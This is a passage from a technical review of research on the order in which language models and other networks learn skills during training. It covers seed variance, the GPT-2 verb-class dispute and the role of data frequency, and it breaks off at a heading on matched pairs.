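Guessing is a further problem for the logic tasks, whose answers are in effect true or false. Liu and colleagues write that their fixed thresholds are above chance for every task. This is true of the 80 per cent threshold, but at 50 per cent a model that has learned only to reply "True" or "False" at random passes a 12-question test 61 per cent of the time. The stricter rule, which requires at least 80 per cent at three checkpoints in a row, is much less vulnerable to guessing. The mean correlation under that rule is still 0.79, so lucky passes cannot be the main source of the agreement.

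Billa avoided most of these difficulties by testing small transformers on 1,000 examples per task. At a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 16 points for ten questions.

### Whether composite skills follow their parts

Besides a shared order, Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns a composite task no earlier than the simple tasks it consists of. They report that this was true in 54 of 76 checks. In 19 checks the model learned the composite before one of its parts (a weak inversion), and in three it learned it before both (a strong inversion). They use 38 composites and do not explain why there are twice as many checks.

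If the order were random, a composite with two parts would come before both of them a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 checks. This happened in only three, so composites do tend to come later. But some of the 54 successes are automatic, because a composite that a model never learns counts as following its parts, whatever happened to the parts. If each composite accounts for two checks, the 12 that require writing a word backwards could account for 24 of the successes. That would leave 30 out of 52, or 58 per cent, still well above the third expected from a random order.

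The order also does not show that the model builds the composite skill from the simple ones. A composite skill, like a long answer, gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model can turn a verb into its "-ing" form 70 per cent of the time and capitalise a word 70 per cent of the time, and its errors on the two are independent, it gets the composite right only 49 per cent of the time, even if it combines them perfectly.

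The inversions may also come more from the tests than from the models. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. In the simple version, the model gives the first letter of a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites start from a single word. Some composites also allow a shortcut. An English word and its French translation often begin with the same letter, so a model can sometimes give the first letter of the translation without being able to translate.

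### The same skill in ten runs

Liu and colleagues had one training run of each model, so they could not measure how much a learning order changes with the seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the seed in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten seeds. They concluded that the same model can acquire the same ability at quite different times depending on its seed, or not at all, which sounds like the opposite of a shared order.

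Their criterion is a form of first-correct time. They test each ability with a single prompt and count it as acquired when the correct next token first becomes the model's top prediction. One prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned to do this by the end of training, though at different points, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, and the pattern was similar for three other abilities, including working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

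To save computation, Baherwani and colleagues did not test every checkpoint. After checking that the final model was right, they repeatedly halved the interval that had to contain the change from wrong to right. This works only if the model never returns to a wrong answer. For the cat in the first table of four photographs, which the network got right at checkpoints 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the search could return 2, 5 or 8 depending on how it rounds. Baherwani and colleagues report checking that their models did not return to wrong answers, in which case the first-correct and lasting-correct times are the same.

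A lucky top prediction is unlikely to explain the dates Baherwani and colleagues report, because the probability of the right token also jumped at that point. The attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, changed at the same time. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, the earlier model gained most of the improvement.

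A single prompt is a narrow test of an ability. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task had different learning times, even within one training run. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore reflect when a model learns to handle a particular prompt rather than when it acquires the general ability. Testing with many prompts would average out some of this variation.

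For some skills, the random seed determines whether a model learns them at all, even when the test is broad. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, reset the final layers of each copy to different random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One group stayed near zero because it did not give answers in the required form, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four options. A fixed threshold of 20 per cent would give the skill a learning time in some copies and class it as never learned in others, although all the copies had the same design and data.

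### Why both findings can be true

A stable order of many tasks is compatible with unstable timing of each one. The logarithm of a task's learning time in a given run can be written as

log(time) = typical value for the task + overall pace of the run + random part.

The pace of the run moves all tasks by the same amount, so it changes their times but not their order. If the random parts are independent, the correlation between two runs is

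correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance of the random part).

Suppose the typical values have a standard deviation of 0.75 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of about 5.6, and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of 2. The correlation is then 0.5625/0.6525, or 0.86. Yet a task typically learned at 100 billion tokens would be learned anywhere between about 26 and 390 billion in 95 per cent of runs, so its timing would seem random to anyone who looked at that task alone.

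The order is more reliable for tasks whose typical times are far apart. By the same numbers, a run learns two tasks in the wrong order only about 1 per cent of the time if their typical times differ by a factor of ten, but about a third of the time if those times are 100 and 150 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their arithmetic problems, describing the order as stable globally but variable locally.

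If all tasks are equally difficult, the variance between them is zero, and so is the correlation. Baherwani and colleagues came close to this case with an artificial task. A small transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the input bits. The model learned the output bits abruptly, in an order that varied with the random seed. This variation is expected, since each output bit follows the same kind of rule and appears equally often in the data.

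In Billa's experiments, which used three seeds for each of six model sizes, the learning times of hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but the models still learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late. The order among the hard tasks is less certain. In one run, the smallest model learned medium-difficulty addition at step 5,700, modular arithmetic at 6,500 and multiplication at 6,900. These times are so close that a different seed could easily change their order.

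A task's learning time can also differ greatly between two models that learn the tasks in nearly the same order. Billa's smallest model learned at step 900 to tell whether a six-bit string has an odd or even number of ones, and a model 18 times larger learned this at step 3,700. The two models' rank correlation across the eight tasks of that difficulty is still 0.95, calculated from Billa's learning times.

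The size of the item also matters, because a study that times whole benchmarks will find more stability across seeds than one that times single questions, even in the same models. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used, found that average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks followed much the same course in all seeds except two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, in which the loss suddenly spiked. But seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers in two science benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Different runs reached similar scores by getting partly different questions right.

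Widely spaced checkpoints hide some of the remaining variation. If checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, as in Liu and colleagues' study, two Pythia runs with different seeds could get the same learning time even if they learn a skill 5,000 steps apart.

Even when the time at which a model learns a skill varies with the seed, it may be predictable within a run. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports fitting a rule to five models and then using it to forecast when six others would learn to continue repeated sequences. The forecasts were based on an early change in attention and had a median error of 5 per cent. If the result holds more widely, the seed would affect when a model learns a skill mainly by affecting when an earlier change like this one happens.

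Liu and colleagues' correlations still need a measure of reliability for comparison. Running the 91 tasks on all ten seeds of Pythia-410M, which is in both studies, would provide one. The correlation between Pythia-410M and OLMo-2 13B is only 0.60, and these runs would help show how much of that disagreement could come from the seed alone.

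## Comparing two kinds of knowledge with two different criteria

Liu and colleagues applied one rule at a time to all 91 skills, so any fault in the rule affected every skill. But some questions about learning order compare two kinds of knowledge that need different tests. One such question is whether a language model learns what a class of words has in common before it learns how the words in that class differ. Answering it requires one criterion for the class and another for the single word. If the class criterion is easier to meet, the class will seem to come first even in a learner that knows nothing about classes. This problem is central to a 2026 dispute about English verbs.

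### Verb classes in GPT-2

Linguists have two main accounts of how children learn grammar. In one, children form general patterns early and use them to learn individual words. In the other, they first store the particular phrases they hear and generalise only gradually. Jian and Manning tested which account better describes how GPT-2 small learns in *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), using 450 checkpoints from a 400,000-step training run. They confirmed the results on three seeds.

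Jian and Manning chose four classes of verbs and compared the classes in pairs that share a preposition. The 35 dative verbs (such as "give" and "sell") and the 36 motion verbs (such as "go" and "walk") take "to". The 16 reciprocal verbs (such as "speak" and "meet") and 16 verbs like "spray" and "load" take "with". After "sold the house to the", the next word is likely to be a recipient, such as "family". After "walked to the", it is more likely to be a place, such as "airport". Jian and Manning cut natural sentences off after "the", recorded the model's probabilities for the next token, and averaged them over all the sentences with a given verb, which gave one probability distribution per verb at each checkpoint.

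To compare two verbs, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)], where H(P) = −Σ p ln p.

H is the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all words. The divergence is 0 if the predicted next-word probabilities are identical for the two verbs, and it is ln 2 (about 0.693) if the verbs have no possible next word in common.

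Jian and Manning then used two measures:

- **Class learning.** For each verb, a one-tailed Mann-Whitney test checks whether its distances to verbs in the other class tend to be larger than its distances to verbs in its own class. The test uses only the ranking of the distances. A verb passes if p is below 0.001.
- **Item learning.** This is the average distance between a verb and the other verbs in its own class. A rise means that the model has begun to treat verbs of the same class differently.

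The first criterion is relative because it compares one set of distances with another, while the second depends on the absolute size of the distances. Jian and Manning gave no numerical threshold for the second criterion in this experiment and read the onsets of learning from their plots.

For the dative and motion verbs, class learning began about 50 steps before item learning. By step 300, when the distances had just started to rise, the two classes were already clearly separate. For the other two classes, both kinds of learning began together. Jian and Manning count this as support for the first account too, because a model that stored examples first should show differences between individual verbs well before any class pattern.

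Jian and Manning also checked whether the text itself could produce this order. They built a baseline that only counts which words occur near each verb in GPT-2's training text, and applied the same distance measure as the counts grew. In this baseline, dative verbs first moved apart and later came back together, and only then were the distances between classes larger than those within the class. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that the counting method lacks.

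### A learner with no classes

Houghton and Kapatsinski replied in *Exemplars in Disguise* (August 2026) that a learner can show the same order without any abstraction. They simulated learners that only memorise. Each learner estimates a verb's distribution only from observations of that verb, so nothing it learns about "give" affects its estimate for "sell". The simulations had 35 verbs in one class, 36 in the other and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some shared by all the verbs, some shared only within its class and some largely its own.

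Houghton and Kapatsinski turned the two measures into exact rules. They set the class onset at the first step where at least 10 per cent of the verbs pass the Mann-Whitney test. The item onset is the first step where the average distance within the classes exceeds 0.01 and stays above it for three steps. They took the 0.01 threshold from Jian and Manning's experiment on sentence structure.

Their first learner has no noise. Its estimate for each verb moves in a straight line from a uniform distribution, where every word is equally likely, to the verb's true distribution:

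estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true distribution,

where α rises from 0 to 1 during learning. Over 5,400 runs, the class onset came first in 85 per cent and the item onset in 12 per cent. In the remaining 3 per cent, neither occurred.

The 85 per cent is an average over the settings that Houghton and Kapatsinski chose. When the verbs' preferences for their words varied little in strength, the class onset always came first. When they varied a lot and verbs of the same class shared few extra words, the class onset came first in only 3 per cent of runs. We therefore can't use the average to estimate how often English verbs would give this result, but a single common case is enough to undermine inferring the kind of learner from the order.

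### Why the class comes first

A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose only four words can follow "to the", and the true probabilities are as follows:

| Verb | family | public | airport | scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sell | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| go | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| walk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The learner starts with 0.25 for every word after every verb, so all the distances are zero. As α rises, they grow like this:

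| α | "give" to "sell" (same class) | "give" to "go" (other class) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.198 |

"Give" is at least five times as far from "go" as from "sell" throughout, even when both distances are tiny. With 35 verbs like these in each class, the Mann-Whitney test would therefore pass at the first step after α rises above zero. The distance between "give" and "sell", which are in the same class, doesn't reach 0.01 until α is about 0.58. Under these two criteria, class learning appears to come much earlier than verb learning, even though the learner approaches the true distributions of all four verbs at the same rate and learns "give" only from "give".

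Using the same absolute threshold for both distances would shorten the delay but not remove it. The distance between classes reaches 0.01 when α is about 0.23, well before the distance within the class does, because the classes differ more than their members do. Using a relative test for both would show no delay. As soon as α is above zero, "give" favours "family" over "public" and "sell" favours "public" over "family", so the learner distinguishes the two verbs. The same learner can therefore show a long delay, a shorter one or none, depending on the criteria.

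A relative test can also pick up something other than the knowledge it is meant to detect. In their experiment on sentence structure, Jian and Manning compared phrases such as "the person that they sold the land to" with "the person thinks that they sold the land to". GPT-2 separated the two groups at the start of training, long before it learned relative clauses, because the word "thinks" appeared in every sentence of one group and none of the other. When they varied that verb, the early separation shrank.

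### How noise reverses the order

Real learners see one word at a time, and the first few may be unrepresentative. Houghton and Kapatsinski's second learner counts the words it observes after each verb and smooths the counts:

estimated probability of a word = (count + k) / (n + kV),

where n is the number of observations of the verb and V is the size of the vocabulary. The constant k acts like k imaginary observations of every word. With a small k, a single real observation changes the estimate a lot. With a large k, it changes it very little.

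Suppose "give" and "sell" have the same true distribution, but by chance the learner has seen "give" before ten different words and "sell" before ten others. The third column of the table shows how far apart the two verbs would seem. The remaining columns show how often each onset came first in the simulations.

| k | Imaginary observations (kV) | Distance after ten words each (calculated) | Class first | Item first | Same time |
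|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.33 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.044 | 0% | 98% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.0051 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0017 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

When k is 0.1 or below, the chance difference alone exceeds 0.01, so the item criterion can be met even when there is nothing specific to either verb to learn. The class test needs more observations because chance differences hide the real ones at first. A larger k shrinks all the distances together, which has little effect on their ranking but delays when they reach a fixed level. By then, the learner has seen enough words for much of the chance variation to average out, and the classes have separated.

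Jian and Manning's counting baseline, which used k = 0.5, may therefore have shown the opposite order to GPT-2 because it reacted strongly to single observations, not because it lacked abstraction. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more common than others, as in real text, the switch to class-first order rose to a k of about 3 to 5, which would put 0.5 on the item-first side.

The values of k are hard to compare across the two papers, though, because the effect of k depends on kV, the number of imaginary observations per verb. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the simulation's has 1,000 words. If the baseline used nearly all of GPT-2's tokens, k = 0.5 would add about 25,000 imaginary observations per verb instead of 500. The baseline also drew on far more text. Rerunning the original baseline with several values of k would be a more direct test than the simulation.

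For their second argument, Jian and Manning tracked the probabilities of four nouns: "family" and "public", which are typical after dative verbs, and "airport" and "scene", typical after motion verbs. A typical noun's probability rose and fell similarly across the verbs of its class until later in training, while the trajectories for verbs of different classes diverged earlier. Houghton and Kapatsinski did not simulate this measure, but a memoriser could produce the early similarity too. In the noiseless learner, the probability of "family" rises steadily after both "give" and "sell", so the two trajectories have a rank correlation of 1, even though the learner never connects the verbs.

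### What the reply leaves open

The simulations show that the order of the two onsets doesn't identify the kind of learning. Houghton and Kapatsinski say that the simulations don't show that GPT-2 memorises or that transformers lack a bias towards abstraction. Jian and Manning don't seem to have published a response. Jasper Jian's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, listed none in September 2026.

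*Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) provides separate evidence that transformers share information between similar contexts. Kapatsinski further trained a pretrained GPT-2 on an artificial language in which every string ends in A or B. The word before the ending is X or Y, and each follows its own group of new words. The groups differ in how often they lead to A, and so do the words within each group. After one pass through the data, GPT-2 had learned the difference between the groups but treated all the words in a group alike. By the twentieth pass, it distinguished the words within each group, but its predictions for rare words had stayed closer to the group average for longer than those for common words.

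This looks like class-first learning with classes the experimenter knows. But every string has X or Y just before the ending, so the model can learn the group difference from a single common word. Dative verbs have no such label, so a model has to infer that they belong together.

Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that this sharing makes a transformer behave like a memoriser with a large k, because both give less weight to single observations. However, a memoriser with a large k moves its estimate for a rare verb towards a uniform distribution, making all unseen words equally likely, while a learner that shares information moves the estimate towards the average for similar verbs. If "bequeath" is rare in the training data and "family" never follows it, only the learner that shares information will rate "family" above "airport".

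They also question whether class knowledge and item knowledge can be separated in a neural network. Part of what a model learns about "give" is what it has in common with "sell", and the same weights store both kinds of knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat the two onsets as the arrival of two separate stores of knowledge. Testing the model on unseen combinations can still show whether experience with one verb has changed its predictions for another, however the network stores what it learned.

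### Tests that a memoriser would fail

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, tested unseen combinations in an artificial language with nested categories. One category, Q, has 40 words, divided into two halves of 20 and then into four quarters of 10. The earlier words in a string determine which quarter the last word must come from. They trained 100 small transformers and summed the probability each gave to the words in the right category, the right half and the right quarter. The sum for the whole category rose first, then the half, then the quarter.

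That order was partly guaranteed. The quarter lies inside the half and the half inside the category, so a larger group's total probability can never be lower than a smaller one's. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the 170 words gives 24 per cent to the category and 6 per cent to the quarter. A memoriser would also reach any given total for the category no later than for the quarter.

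Another result from the same experiment is much harder to explain by memorisation. At step 15,000, one model ranked all 40 words of Q above every other word but mixed up the quarters, rating some combinations that never occur in the language above others from its training data. A model that only memorised would give every unseen combination the same low probability, so it could not rank unseen combinations above familiar ones, or prefer unseen words from Q to unseen words from other categories. Each model had only one layer and represented each word with four numbers, which may have forced it to treat similar words alike at first. The same might not be true of GPT-2.

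In a later study, *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured both kinds of knowledge on one scale, the number of bits a model needs to encode a six-word string. They built a language of 60 words in six categories of ten. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits. A model that has learned the categories and their two possible orders perfectly, but has memorised no particular string, needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10, or 20.9 bits, where the extra bit encodes the choice between the two orders. A model that needs fewer than 20.9 bits for its training strings must have memorised something about them.

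In models of three sizes, the bits needed for training strings and for held-out strings fell together towards 20.9. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the two larger models, the training strings later fell below it, while the held-out strings became harder to predict. The shared fall is better evidence that the models learned classes before items than the order in which two different criteria are first met, because a model that only memorised would have improved only on the training strings. But the particular strings in this language carry no useful information beyond their categories, so memorising them doesn't help the model predict new ones. English verbs have individual preferences, and learning these does improve predictions, so a model might learn items earlier in English.

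### Checking criteria on learners with a known order

Before using different criteria to compare when two kinds of knowledge appear, researchers should test both criteria on artificial learners whose order of learning they already know. One learner should have no class knowledge, like Houghton and Kapatsinski's memorisers, and another should learn classes first. If the criteria give "class first" for both learners, the same result for GPT-2 is not evidence that it learned classes first.

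Simple networks could serve as the second learner. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses linear networks, whose learning can be worked out mathematically. Deep linear networks separate broad categories before finer ones and shallow ones do not, so comparing the two would be a useful test. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives a similar coarse-to-fine order for a simplified model of next-token prediction, and reports that a two-layer transformer learned to tell animals from plants before learning finer distinctions.

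The artificial learners also have to resemble the real model in ways that affect the criteria. Houghton and Kapatsinski's artificial learners start with a distance of zero between all verbs, but in the first checkpoint they examined of a 125-million-parameter transformer, verbs were already 0.0074 apart, both within and between classes. That is three quarters of the way to the item threshold before the model has learned anything about the classes. Jian and Manning avoided this problem in their experiment on sentence structure by requiring a rise of 0.01 above the average of the first 30 steps. Houghton and Kapatsinski write that they could not check their thresholds against GPT-2 because its intermediate checkpoints are not public, but Jian and Manning list them as freely available, so someone could still run that check.

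*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Pythia and OLMo models learn word forms before meanings, but it uses a different criterion for each. For word forms, it measures when the probability of a correct form, such as "books" after "I love", begins to rise. In Pythia this happened by about 100 million tokens. For meanings, it measures when a word's internal representation begins to grow more similar to its representation at the final checkpoint, which happened only after 1 billion tokens.

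The second measure shows when a representation approaches its final state, which may be long after the model can use it. It also covers the same words as the first measure, and the representations of those words contain information about both form and meaning. The result could therefore mean only that a model starts to predict words correctly before its representations of them settle. One could test this by training a small model on an artificial language in which forms and meanings are equally common and equally easy to learn, and checking whether the two measures still indicate that forms are learned first.

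## How data frequency creates or hides a shared learning order

Two networks can learn items in the same order because some items are much more common than others in the data they both trained on. They can also learn items in different orders, even when the same items are easy for both, because their training data contain the items at different frequencies. The size of either effect depends on how much the items vary in frequency compared with how much they vary in difficulty.

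### Difficulty divided by frequency

Minniti and colleagues derive their formula for learning time from the way training adjusts the weights. They treat training as the acquisition of separate computations, such as identifying a noun phrase, each of which helps with some of the examples. Let p be the share of examples that need a given computation, and s the average progress towards it that one such example contributes. If the other examples neither help nor hinder, an average training step brings progress of η × p × s, where η is the learning rate. A network that needs progress d before the computation works reliably will take

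T = d / (η × p × s)

steps. Minniti and colleagues combine d and s into one measure of difficulty, κ = d/s, which is high when the solution is far away or when each example gives little help in reaching it. With a constant learning rate, the result is

learning time ∝ difficulty / frequency = κ / p.

Difficulty here depends on what the network can already do. For example, computing x⁸ is easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times.

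Suppose η is 1. One pattern has a difficulty of 60 and occurs in 10 per cent of examples, and another has a difficulty of 20 and occurs in 1 per cent. The network learns the harder pattern first, at step 600, and the easier one at step 2,000, because the harder pattern is three times as difficult but ten times as common.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log(learning time) = log(difficulty) − log(frequency) + constant.

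Now suppose that the natural logarithms of frequency and difficulty vary independently across items, with bell-shaped distributions and standard deviations of 2 and 1. One standard deviation is then a factor of about 7.4 in frequency and 2.7 in difficulty. The variances add, so the logarithm of learning time has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. If two networks have the same data but unrelated difficulties, they share only the frequency term, and their log learning times have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.80. The correlation falls to 1/5, or 0.20, if they have identical difficulties but unrelated data frequencies.

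| Spread of log frequency | Spread of log difficulty | Correlation with same frequencies, unrelated difficulties | Correlation with same difficulties, unrelated frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Two networks that share only their data could therefore have a correlation of 0.80, and two networks for which every item is equally difficult could have a correlation of 0.20.

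Training the two networks on different texts does not solve the problem, because word frequencies are similar in most texts. Chang and Bergen found a correlation of 0.78 between the log frequencies of the words they studied in speech to children and in their models' training text, which was books and Wikipedia articles. With spreads of 2 and 1, the correlation between networks trained on these two texts would be 0.8 × 0.78, or 0.62, even if the difficulties were unrelated.

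### Tasks with known frequencies

Minniti and colleagues tested the formula on artificial tasks whose frequencies they could set. In one experiment, a small network learned 64 tasks at once. For each task, the network had to discover which two bits in a long string mattered and predict whether they differed. The most common task appeared 64 times as often as the rarest.

The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, and it was −0.77 and −0.71 in two runs with fresh seeds. When the experimenters reassigned the frequencies so that different tasks became the common ones, the correlations were −0.71 and −0.63. The learning order thus changed with the frequencies, so the common tasks were not learned earlier simply because they were easier. But none of these correlations is close to −1, so other factors also affected learning time, even among tasks of the same form. Minniti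 and colleagues suggest that some tasks were harder to optimise than others, and that tasks affected one another by using the same bits.

Even these imperfect correlations would make two runs look alike. If one run has a correlation of −0.80 with frequency, another has −0.77, and frequency is all they have in common, the correlation between the two runs will be about 0.62.

Another experiment used pairs of tasks in which the "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with a further comparison of bits. The experiment kept the tasks the same and changed only how often they appeared. When child tasks were 1.1 times as common as parent tasks, the network learned the child first in none of 96 cases. It did so in 7 cases when child tasks were twice as common, and in 73 when they were five times as common. According to the formula, the network learns the child first when the child's advantage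 in frequency exceeds its extra difficulty, so a typical child task seems to have been between two and five times as difficult as its parent.

Liu and colleagues found that models usually learn composite skills no earlier than the simple skills that make them up. Data frequency could produce this order. For example, capital letters are probably far more common in ordinary text than capitalised "-ing" forms of verbs, so a model could learn to capitalise first even if the composite skill did not depend on it.

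In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.98, almost exactly the inverse relation that the formula predicts. Frequency accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in log learning time, and each extra level of the hierarchy added about 14 per cent to the time. The 91 per cent figure depends on the range of frequencies that the experimenters chose, and would have been zero if all 60 tasks had been equally common, so it does not show that depth is unimportant.

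Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, show that frequency alone fails to predict the order once complexity varies. They trained networks on 32 tasks at once, each made up of several features of decreasing strength. A network with N internal units can represent N features in total. Huang and colleagues proved that the best choice is to keep the N features with the highest utility, where

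utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

Suppose a simple task makes up 60 per cent of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/8 and 1/27, while a complex task makes up 10 per cent and has features of strength 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Multiplying each feature's strength by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.6, 0.075 and 0.022 for the simple task, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.033 for the complex one. A network with five units keeps all three features of the complex task but only two of the simple one, although the simple task is six times as common.

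In the experiments too, when the rarest tasks were also the most complex, the third feature of the rarest task fitted into narrower networks than the third feature of some more common tasks. The utility rule still predicted the loss on each task. These experiments ordered features by network width rather than training time, though Huang and colleagues expect training to follow a similar sequence.

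They also inserted an artificial task into the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They gave 100 ordinary tokens hidden values from 0 to 99, and the models had to learn from examples which of two tokens had the lower value. They varied only the task's frequency between runs, so its difficulty for a given model was constant. The models learned the task earlier when it was more common, and at the lowest frequencies only the larger models learned it.

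How often an item appears in the training data can affect whether a model learns it at all, as well as when. Two small models trained on the same text tend to fail on the same rare tasks, which raises the rank correlation between their learning orders.

### Word frequency in real text

In Chang and Bergen's four language models, log frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variance in learning time for words on the children's checklist. The words that all four models learned earliest, such as "the" and "and", were in the top 3 per cent by frequency, and those they all learned last, such as "giraffe" and "popsicle", were in the bottom 15 per cent.

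For single tokens in context, Chang and colleagues found that log frequency explained 76.3 per cent of the variance. Adding five other properties, including how well the four preceding tokens predicted the token, raised this only to 78.1 per cent. With the invented spreads of 2 and 1, the formula gives 80 per cent for frequency alone, so those spreads are fairly close to what real text produces.

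Part of this relation comes from the criterion. Both studies used the halfway rule, which a model can sometimes meet just by learning how common a word is. This is more likely for common words, and the model usually has to use context to meet the rule for rare ones. If the criterion required the model to use context for every word, the relation with frequency might be weaker.

Log frequency alone explained only 1 per cent of the variance in when children learned words. But when Chang and Bergen accounted for word class, word length, concreteness and the length of the sentences in which a word appears, children did learn more common words earlier. Grammatical words like "if" had hidden this effect, because they are very common in speech to children but difficult, so children learn them late. Differences in frequency can likewise hide the effect of difficulty.

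Frequency also makes models' predictions more similar. Chang and colleagues compared the surprisals that five training runs gave to the same tokens. The surprisals were most similar across runs around step 1,000, almost exactly when the models' predictions best matched plain word frequency. The similarity fell slowly as the models learned longer sequences of words, then rose again later in training.

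In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same sequence across more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from Mamba and RWKV models, which are not transformers. In every model, predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the probability of a word given the one before it, and so on up to sequences of five words. A word's frequency, its probability given the four preceding words and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the log-probabilities that a model gave to words.

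The figure of 98 per cent describes a model's predictions, not learning times, at the point in training when those predictions depend most on word frequency. The share at that point ranged from 86 to 98 per cent across models. It then fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models. The results hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues counted words in text that the model had not trained on, which is further evidence that using different training texts does little to remove the effect of frequency.

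Statistics from the training text can also predict when a model will learn a particular fact. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared the right answer to each question with a wrong alternative. Picozzi counted a fact as learned from the step after which the right answer's log-probability lead stayed above a fixed threshold, which is a form of lasting-correct time. Before looking at any training run, Picozzi measured how strongly single words, pairs and triples in the training text favoured the right answer. A rule fitted to one set of facts then predicted the learning times of new facts in Pythia models of three sizes.

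The median error was a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in training steps. So if the rule predicts that a model will learn a fact at step 10,000, there is about an even chance that the model actually learns it between roughly step 5,500 and step 18,000. The rule is accurate enough to separate facts learned early from facts learned late, but not to order facts with similar learning times. Wang and colleagues likewise report that the learning times they fitted to single tokens are consistent with token frequency.

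### What frequency means for a photograph

In ordinary image training, each photograph appears once per epoch, so all photographs are equally frequent in the literal sense. But they differ in how many other training photographs help the network learn the same thing. The p in Minniti and colleagues' formula covers this case because it is the share of examples that need a given computation.

Suppose a training set has 5,000 photographs of birds, including 2,000 of small garden birds and 50 of ostriches. In each epoch, the network has 2,000 chances to learn what garden birds look like and 50 to learn what ostriches look like. If the two were equally difficult and had nothing in common, the network would take 40 times as long to learn the ostriches, according to the formula.

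This fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that networks learn a photograph early when many others support it. It also suggests another explanation for why Hacohen and colleagues found nearly the same learning order in networks trained on separate parts of Fashion MNIST. The networks shared no training pictures, but each part of the dataset presumably had similar proportions of typical and unusual boots. Differences in what is typical of each dataset might also explain why Pliushch and colleagues found that networks agreed first on simple images in one dataset and on complex ones in another.

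The number of similar photographs cannot be the whole explanation, however, because AdaBoost learned the same photographs as Hacohen and colleagues' networks in a quite different order. One could reply that similarity depends on the learner. If a truck appears on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, a convolutional network can use the same pattern detectors for both, while a method that works directly on pixels may have to learn them separately. But then the number of similar examples depends on the learner as well as the data.

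This makes frequency hard to measure for images. Counting near neighbours by their pixels does not depend on any network, but it misses most of the similarities that networks use. Counting them by a trained network's activations captures more of these similarities, but the reasoning is partly circular, since the network may have placed two photographs close together only because it learned what they have in common. A clearer test would be to remove nine tenths of the garden birds, train again and check whether the network learns the remaining ones later than before.

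### Removing the effect of frequency

The most direct way to control for frequency is to make every item equally common, as Baherwani and colleagues did with the output bits in their artificial task. Ordinary text is much harder to equalise. If a developer repeats every sentence containing "giraffe" until the word is as common as "dog", the model trains on many copies of a few sentences, which it can memorise. The other words in those sentences also become more common. Equal counts also do not give a composite skill and its parts equal practice, because every example of the composite skill also exercises its parts.

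Experimenters can instead reassign the frequencies at random for each run. The correlation between two such runs then estimates the share of the variance that comes from difficulty, which is 20 per cent if frequency has a spread of 2 and difficulty a spread of 1. This works for artificial tasks and for tasks inserted into text. It would not work for the word "the", because changing its frequency would mean changing the English in the text.

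#### Matched pairs

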